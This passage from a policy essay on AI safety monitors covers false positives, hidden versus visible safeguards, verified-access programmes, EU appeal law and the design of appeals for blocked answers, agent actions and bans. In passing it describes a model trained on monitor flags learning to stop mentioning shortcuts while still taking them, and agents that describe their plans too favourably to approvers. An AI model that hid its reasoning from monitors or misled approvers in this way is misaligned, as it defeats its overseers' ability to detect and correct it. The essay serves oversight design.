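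The objection is that each hidden false positive does much more damage. Someone who sees a refusal can go elsewhere, but someone who gets a deliberately poor answer may build on it for days or publish a false conclusion about what the model can do. Suppose a visible safeguard wrongly flags 3,000 requests at a cost of 50 cents each, or $1,500 in total. A silent one that wrongly flags only 300 requests but wastes $100 of the user's time on each costs $30,000. Silent safeguards also affect users who are never flagged, because they can no longer tell whether a bad answer is deliberate. And the developer loses its users' help in finding mistakes.

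Critics made this objection within hours. Sharon Goldman of Fortune summarised their view, which was that a tool should at least either do what someone asks or tell them it won't. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported fears that the restrictions, and especially the secrecy, would hinder academic research. Anthropic apologised, called silence "the wrong tradeoff", and replaced the hidden safeguard with a visible fallback. It also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

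By September, however, AI development was one of the three categories in which Anthropic reported its lowest false positive rates. This suggests that Anthropic needed more time to make the safeguard precise but didn't need to keep it secret, though it didn't publish the rates or say how well the visible safeguard resists attacks.

Making the fallback visible let users know when the restriction applied, but it did not answer objections to the restriction itself. Willison wanted Anthropic to drop it altogether. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that the company would still use its best model for its own frontier research while hindering others.

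Social media's version of this practice is the shadowban, which hides a user's posts from everyone else without telling the user. Reddit replaced shadowbans with account suspensions in 2015. A reasonable compromise for AI monitors is to tell users that a safeguard acted, and in what general category, without revealing exactly what triggered it. Silent logging is easier to defend because it doesn't corrupt the answer, provided the developer discloses the practice in general.

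### Verified access

A developer can also reduce false positives by finding out who is asking. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber does this for security professionals, whose requests often look just like an attacker's. Verification changes the base rate. Suppose a service receives 10,000 risky-looking cybersecurity requests a day, of which 100 are harmful, and a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false positive. The cost rule then gives these standards:

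| Group | Requests | Harmful | When to flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone together | 10,000 | 100 | Unless the evidence favours innocence by 10 to 1 |
| Verified professionals | 9,000 | 1 | Only if the evidence favours harm by 9 to 1 |
| Everyone else, once the professionals have left | 1,000 | 99 | Unless the evidence favours innocence by 110 to 1 |

The professionals benefit greatly, even though the classifier hasn't changed. But the harmless users who remain are worse off, because one in ten requests from their group is now harmful. A student teaching herself security will look more suspicious after the professionals verify themselves, though her behavior is the same.

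The table also assumes that few attackers get verified, but attackers have a strong reason to steal verified accounts, particularly ones that give access to a more capable model. When Anthropic let some users bypass its weapons classifiers in 2025, it vetted them manually. It checked their legitimacy, their compliance with its policies and, presumably because of the risk of theft, their information security.

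As of June 2026, OpenAI's terms for Trusted Access described three levels: the ordinary GPT-5.5, the same model with more precise safeguards for verified defenders, and GPT-5.5-Cyber for authorised attacks on test systems. Applicants may have to describe their organisation, its security skills and the work they want to do. OpenAI reviews each request, and buying a contract doesn't guarantee access to GPT-5.5-Cyber.

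Anthropic says its Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals in the field access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that allow more biology work. This could help the vaccine researchers whom Fable 5 still blocks.

These programmes have costs of their own:

- Delay: a researcher who hits a block in the middle of an urgent investigation has to apply and wait. Approval doesn't remove every safeguard either, so a verified user may still have to send OpenAI's support staff the details of a blocked request.
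- Privacy: applicants reveal who they are and what they are working on. Trusted Access doesn't automatically include "zero data retention", an arrangement under which OpenAI doesn't keep customers' data, and this could be a serious problem for a firm that handles its clients' security flaws.
- Exclusion: OpenAI considers how much an applicant could strengthen cybersecurity in general, which favours established organisations over hobbyists. It also forbids customers to pass the access on, so a start-up can't build it into a product. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is open only to select institutions that have service agreements with the company, although OpenAI admits that its standard safeguards cause "high friction" for some researchers.

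Verified access therefore works best when the default system also serves people who don't have it. Independent researchers and students still need a classifier that makes few mistakes and a fallback that gives them something useful when their requests are wrongly flagged.

### Flags as training penalties

If a developer trains a model by penalising whatever its monitor flags, the model may learn to avoid flags instead of bad behaviour. Suppose the monitor reads the model's written reasoning, and the developer penalises any mention of taking a shortcut. The model may learn to stop mentioning shortcuts while still taking them. The number of flags would then fall sharply, which would look like an improvement, but the monitor would be much less able to detect the problem.

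False positives make such penalties worse, because the model also learns to avoid harmless work. A developer that trains on flags anyway should keep at least one monitor out of training to check whether the behaviour has actually changed.

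## What should an appeal process for AI monitors look like?

AI developers should fix as many mistaken flags as they can before anyone complains, since most people never do. They should save human reviewers for the people with the most to lose, mainly those whose accounts they have closed. Users will appeal more often if they think they can win. Fiala and Husovec's laboratory experiment is the clearest test of that idea.

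### An experiment with mazes

The researchers paired up 148 students at Tilburg University in the Netherlands. In each pair, one student played an online platform and the other played a user, although the instructions called them only players A and B. They swapped roles every five rounds.

The students judged mazes in place of real posts. The platform had 15 seconds to decide whether a maze had a way through. "Yes" counted as removing the user's material and "no" as leaving it up. Half the mazes had a way through, so removal was right half the time. The user had 30 seconds to study the maze, because people usually know their own material better than a platform does.

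The payoffs copied the lopsided incentives of takedown law. The user and the platform each started every round with 10 tokens. A removal took 4 tokens from the user and none from the platform, whether or not it was correct. Each time the platform wrongly left something up, its risk of losing everything it had earned in those five rounds rose by 10 percentage points.

In the baseline game, the user could pay 2 tokens to send a counter-notice. It took effect only a quarter of the time, a rate the researchers thought was generous compared with real life. When it did, the platform could change its decision or lose a token.

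The other version added an outside dispute body, a computer program that always ruled correctly. A user whose counter-notice had failed could pay 5 more tokens to take the case there. If the user won a dispute over a removal, the platform had to reverse it and pay the user 8 tokens, and the user also got back the 4 lost to the removal. The counter-notice and the dispute together cost 7 tokens and a win returned 12, so pursuing both was worthwhile only for users who were at least 58% sure they were right (7/12).

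Everyone played 15 rounds of the baseline game first. Then about half the students played 15 rounds with the dispute body, while the others continued as before. In those last 15 rounds:

| | Baseline | With the dispute body |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong removals, as a share of platforms' first decisions | 30% | 19% |
| Material wrongly left up, as a share of platforms' first decisions | 12% | 18% |
| Removals that users contested | 12% | 44% |
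| Final outcomes that were correct | 58% | 75% |
| Platform's average earnings per round | 9.44 tokens | 8.22 tokens |
| User's average earnings per round | 7.24 tokens | 8.19 tokens |

In the baseline game, platforms got 28% of their first decisions wrong in the first half and 42% in the second, as they learned that removal was safe. Users learned that contesting removals was pointless, and the share they contested fell from 20% to 12%.

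The dispute body made platforms less eager to remove material, but it didn't clearly make their decisions more accurate. Wrong removals fell, but platforms also wrongly left more material up, so the share of first decisions that were wrong fell only from 42% to 37%, which could be due to chance. Accuracy rose from 61% to 74% on easy mazes but stayed at about 55% on hard ones.

Most of the 17-point rise in correct outcomes came from user complaints. About 11 points came from the dispute body overruling platforms, 1 from platforms changing their minds after a counter-notice, and 5 from platforms' first decisions. Users took 90 of 97 eligible disputes to the dispute body and won 58. Platforms bore the cost, but the two players' combined earnings hardly changed.

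In a laboratory, researchers can study how people respond to incentives while knowing the right answer to every case, which nobody does on a real platform. But some of the result comes from the design, because a dispute body that never makes a mistake is bound to improve accuracy if people use it. No student played a copyright owner or a victim of harmful material, and the platform couldn't retaliate against a user who complained. The result is also weaker when the students who got the dispute body are compared with their own earlier performance. Their share of correct outcomes rose only from 70% in the first half to 75% in the second, which could again be chance. Fiala and Husovec attribute the weaker result to errors becoming more common with experience, as they did in the baseline game.

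The experiment also deals with only one reason people stay silent, which is that they expect to lose. A better chance of winning doesn't help somebody who is afraid of a lawsuit or who has lost too little to bother.

### Who has to act, and what happens meanwhile

Real laws differ from the experiment, and from each other, in who has to make the next move:

| Law | Who must act | What happens meanwhile | Who decides | Who pays |
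|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMCA, section 512(g) | The user sends a counter-notice, then the copyright owner has to sue | The material stays down for 10 to 14 business days | Nobody, unless the owner sues | Each side, at least at first |
| DSA, article 20 | The user complains to the platform | The restriction normally stays | The platform, but not by automation alone | The platform |
| DSA, article 21 | The user goes to an outside body | The restriction normally stays | The outside body, without binding the platform | Mostly the platform |
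| Germany's 2021 copyright law, for short excerpts | The copyright owner complains | The excerpt normally stays up | A person, within a week | The platform |

The German law is unusual because delay helps the user. If an excerpt is presumed lawful, the platform has to leave it up until someone has decided the owner's complaint. The presumption can cover excerpts that use less than half of a work and combine that part with other material. They can include up to 15 seconds of a film or song, or 160 characters of text, as long as the use is not commercial. Longer excerpts can qualify if the user marks them as lawful, for instance as parody. However, a trusted copyright owner can have an excerpt blocked at once if a person has checked it and waiting would do serious economic damage.

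The DSA relies more on explanations and complaints. Article 17 requires platforms to give a statement of reasons for a restriction. Eder (2024) points out in *Making Systemic Risk Assessments Work* that this includes even demotions and shadowbans, which platforms used to impose without telling anyone. A similar rule for AI would cover a hidden safeguard like the one Fable 5 launched with. To prevent abuse, Article 23 requires platforms to warn people who keep sending obviously unfounded complaints, and then to stop processing their complaints for a while.

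Article 21 resembles the experiment's dispute body, and Fiala and Husovec saw an early draft as a version of their proposal. That draft made the outside body's decisions binding, but the final law doesn't. Appeals Centre Europe takes 65 days on average to decide a case. It sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on complaints from three civil society groups about posts left online, and knows of only a handful that the platforms carried out. Users in the experiment complained because winning changed the outcome, so a dispute body that platforms can ignore may not have the same effect.

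### Which DSA duties reach AI services?

As of December 2026, people who use chatbots in the EU have weaker appeal rights than people who use social media. *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2022), the formal text of the DSA, requires hosting services, which store material for their users, to give reasons for their decisions. Its duties on complaints and outside disputes apply only to online platforms, which also make that material public.

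In *Between search and platform*, Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argue that ChatGPT is partly a search engine and partly a platform. They consider it a hosting service because it stores what users type. They also consider it an online platform because users can build their own versions of ChatGPT, called custom GPTs, and publish them for others to use. Private prompts don't make it an online platform, since they don't reach the public. The model's answers are not hosted material, because the model produces them rather than the user. Other scholars doubt that generative AI counts as hosting.

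If Lorente and Gardhouse are right, someone whose published GPT is removed by OpenAI can use all of these rights. Someone banned for private prompts should get a statement of reasons, but probably can't insist on an internal complaint or an outside dispute. Someone whose answer is blocked by a classifier may have no rights under these articles, because the user didn't post the answer.

The Commission's decision in August to designate ChatGPT a very large online search engine doesn't fill this gap, because the extra duties it brings concern risks to society, not individual complaints. The designation was the first for an AI chatbot, according to Hajdari (2026), *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*. ChatGPT's search function had about 185.6 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September, according to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*.

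The Next Web interprets the designation as covering ChatGPT's information retrieval but not its chat function. Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case for making OpenAI assess the risks of the chat function too, as a related system. In its DSA report, OpenAI tells users they can challenge "certain moderation decisions" under article 20, but it doesn't specify which ones.

### Do appeals fix anything?

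In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022), the legal scholar Evelyn Douek argues that lawmakers expect too much of appeals, and that giving users more and more rights to individual review produces "accountability theatre". Platforms make far too many decisions for anyone to treat each one like a court case. Douek wants regulators to concentrate on the earlier decisions that matter most, which companies make when they write their rules and design their systems.

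This objection is even stronger for AI monitors. Suppose a developer blocks all virology questions, and a vaccine researcher appeals. The reviewer will confirm that the question was about virology and reject the appeal, even if the rule is bad. Users also can't appeal the threshold at which a classifier flags a message. A developer could answer every appeal promptly and fairly while its classifier made the same mistake thousands of times a day.

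An appeal gives a remedy to someone who has already lost their account, which neither an audit nor a later improvement to the classifier does.

Appeals can also find errors that random audits miss. Suppose a fault in the example service wrongly flags 20 requests a day, all in Slovak. Auditors who read 400 of the day's 5,090 flags would find one or two of them and would probably not notice a pattern. If a quarter of the affected users reported the mistake, the developer would get five similar reports a day. Groups can make such patterns easier to see. The Slovak organisation digiQ sent Appeals Centre Europe hateful posts that platforms had left up. Most had escaped the platforms' automated filters or had never been assessed. The Centre disagreed with the platform in 84% of the digiQ cases it could examine. A biologists' association could collect its members' blocked questions in the same way.

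Eder treats individual remedies and service-wide risk assessments as complements, which seems right. The DSA requires the assessments because individual remedies can't reach many of the most important parts of a moderation system. An AI developer similarly needs audits to learn how often its monitors are wrong, as well as appeals to help people who were wrongly flagged.

### Three kinds of appeal

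A blocked answer may cost a user a minute, and a ban may cost them their work, so one procedure can't suit both. This is a possible design:

| | Blocked answer | Stopped agent action | Banned account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | General category, such as cybersecurity | The rule, and what evidence was missing | The rule, the dates and examples from the user's own messages |
| First step | Automatic second check | The agent tries another way | The user fills in a short form |
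| Final decision | The second check | The user, unless other people could be harmed | A person who had no part in the ban |
| Deadline | Seconds | None, but the agent carries on with other work | Five business days |
| Meanwhile | An answer from a weaker model | The action waits | The user can download their data |

### A blocked answer

The best appeal process for a blocked answer is usually automatic. The developer runs a slower, more accurate check on every flagged request and releases the answer if it passes, without the user having to appeal.

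Running that check only when users request it gives much worse results than running it on every flag. Suppose the check clears 80% of the flagged requests that are harmless and mistakenly clears 5% of the harmful ones. The example service flags 5,000 harmless requests and 90 harmful ones a day. Checking all of them frees 4,000 harmless requests and lets four or five harmful ones through. If users have to request the check and one in 20 honest users does, it frees only 200. Attackers have good reason to request it, so just as many harmful requests get through.

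The automatic version therefore unblocks nearly 900 harmless requests for each extra miss, and the button unblocks about 44. If a miss is more than about 900 times as bad as a false positive, the developer shouldn't release answers based on this check. It should use a better check, or keep the block and offer the weaker model's answer.

OpenAI uses an automatic check for cybersecurity and biology requests to some GPT-5.6 models. If the check passes, the answer continues. Otherwise, the user sees the message "This content can't be shown". Users can give the response a thumbs-down, but this doesn't immediately lift any extra checks on their account. If a clearly harmless request keeps getting blocked, they can write to OpenAI's support staff, but this is a lot of work for someone who wanted one answer, because they are asked to include the exact message, the model, the time, the request number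 and a description of the task.

A one-click report should attach those details automatically. This would help the developer see where to look for mistakes, though it wouldn't release the answer. Naming the general category reveals little, because a person who asked for malware already knows the subject. An attacker would gain much more from learning which phrase triggered the classifier.

Developers should also be careful about training on these reports. An attacker with a thousand accounts could report harmful requests as harmless and hope that the next classifier learns to allow them. A simple defence is to have judges read a sample of the reports before training and to limit how much any one account's reports count.

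### A stopped agent action

When an action gate stops an agent, the question is often whether the user wanted the action. The user can best answer that, so this appeal doesn't need the developer's staff. The agent should first receive the reason for the block and look for a safer way, as in Claude Code. If there isn't one, the user should decide whether to allow the action.

An approval request should show the user what the command would do, not just the command. For example, a useful request to delete an old branch from a team's shared code would include the branch's name, who last changed it, whether anyone could restore it, and the exact instruction the agent was following. The gate or another trusted program should write this summary, because a misguided agent might describe its plan too favourably. Requests that can wait should appear together at the end of the task, since people stop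 reading prompts that interrupt them all day.

The user shouldn't make the final decision when someone else could get hurt, because a user who is attacking a stranger's server will approve the attack. The action should then stay blocked, and a user who thinks the block is wrong can report it as they would a blocked answer.

If an attacker has planted instructions in something the agent read, the agent could use each explanation of a block to prepare a better attempt. The gate can limit this risk by naming the rule and the missing evidence, such as "the command doesn't show which folder it deletes", while keeping its score and threshold secret. An agent could also wear the user down by asking repeatedly, so the gate should not forward repeated requests for substantially the same action to the user.

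Similarly, when Auto-review denies an action, OpenAI's Codex looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user.

### A banned account

Bans justify the most expensive appeal process, because they do the most damage and there are far fewer appeals than flags. A developer can afford to have a person read every appeal even if it can't afford to have one approve every ban. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026. If each took a person ten minutes, that would be about 66,000 hours of work, or roughly 70 full-time reviewers. Spending ten minutes on each of the 11.4 million bans would take about 2,000 reviewers.

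Anthropic already offers part of this process. Banned users can log in to the closed account and appeal through a form. They can also export their data without contacting anyone, although Anthropic may restrict the export depending on the violation. If Anthropic has paused an organisation because of unusual activity, a member whose own account is in good standing can press a button to request a review. People who have only been warned must send an email. Anthropic promises no deadline and warns that replies are taking longer than usual.

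OpenAI bans people only "in a very limited set of circumstances", according to its *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, and more often warns them or blocks an answer. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* says the company "may notify" users of its reasons, and that they can appeal by email or through its support service. OpenAI says only that it "may reassess" the case, but promises to reverse its decision if the appeal succeeds. OpenAI's *UK Online Safety Act* sets a target of 10 business days for appeals from British users, with more time for complex cases.

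The biggest improvement either company could make is to send a specific notice. Belo's staff couldn't answer an accusation that referred only to "a high volume of signals". A notice could name the rule and quote the messages that supposedly broke it. An attacker would learn less from this than one might expect, since the attacker wrote those messages. The developer can still keep its detection methods secret. It may need to delay the notice if the police are investigating, because a warned suspect could destroy evidence.

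The developer can ignore a deadline unless missing it has a consequence. If five business days pass without a decision, the user could get back limited access to a weaker model that is already public. A senior reviewer could extend the ban in writing if even that access seemed dangerous. This borrows from the German law, which leaves material up while somebody decides but allows an exception in emergencies. Automatically restoring full access would be reckless, because attackers could flood the appeal team with cases until it missed its deadlines.

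Spammers are most likely to abuse ban appeals, since they can run thousands of accounts. A company could follow the DSA's approach by allowing one appeal per ban and giving people who keep sending hopeless appeals a warning, then a temporary block. A fee would also discourage spammers, as it discouraged weak complaints in the maze experiment, but it would keep out some honest people who can't pay. A refundable deposit is better because honest users would get their money back unless the appeal was obviously baseless, while a spammer appealing 1,000 bans at $5 an account would risk $5,000.

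Users who lose the internal appeal should be able to appeal a ban to an outside body. For this to work like the experiment, the developer would have to share the relevant conversations with the user's consent, obey the decision, and pay the costs when it loses. But the payment shouldn't be too large. Fiala and Husovec warn that heavy penalties could make platforms leave illegal material up to avoid disputes, and a developer could likewise become afraid to ban dangerous users.

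### One reversal, many corrections

Most people with a wrongful flag won't appeal, so each successful appeal should also help the others. Suppose one wrongly banned user in ten appeals and wins. Correcting only those cases fixes 10% of the mistakes. If the developer then looks for similar cases and finds half of the rest, it fixes 55%. After a reversal, it should:

1. Find out why the flag was wrong. The cause might be a bad entry in a matching database, a classifier mistake or a rule that is too broad.
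2. Search for other flags with the same cause, including ones that nobody contested.
3. Recheck those cases, and restore whatever the monitor wrongly blocked or closed.
4. Remove any warnings, strikes or extra account checks that resulted from the flags, and tell the users.
5. Correct the cause and add the case to the tests that the next version of the monitor has to pass.

The third step is easy for images, because an exact copy of a wrongly banned cartoon is as harmless as the original. It is harder for text, because the same question about a chemical can be innocent in one conversation and alarming in another. The developer should therefore recheck each conversation as a whole. Otherwise an attacker could win an appeal over an innocent version of a request and get the dangerous versions released too.

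A rule that is too broad needs different treatment, because a reviewer who applies it faithfully will uphold the flags it produces. Reviewers should be able to mark a case as correctly decided under a bad rule. When a rule gets enough of these marks, the people who wrote it should have to change it or explain publicly why they won't.
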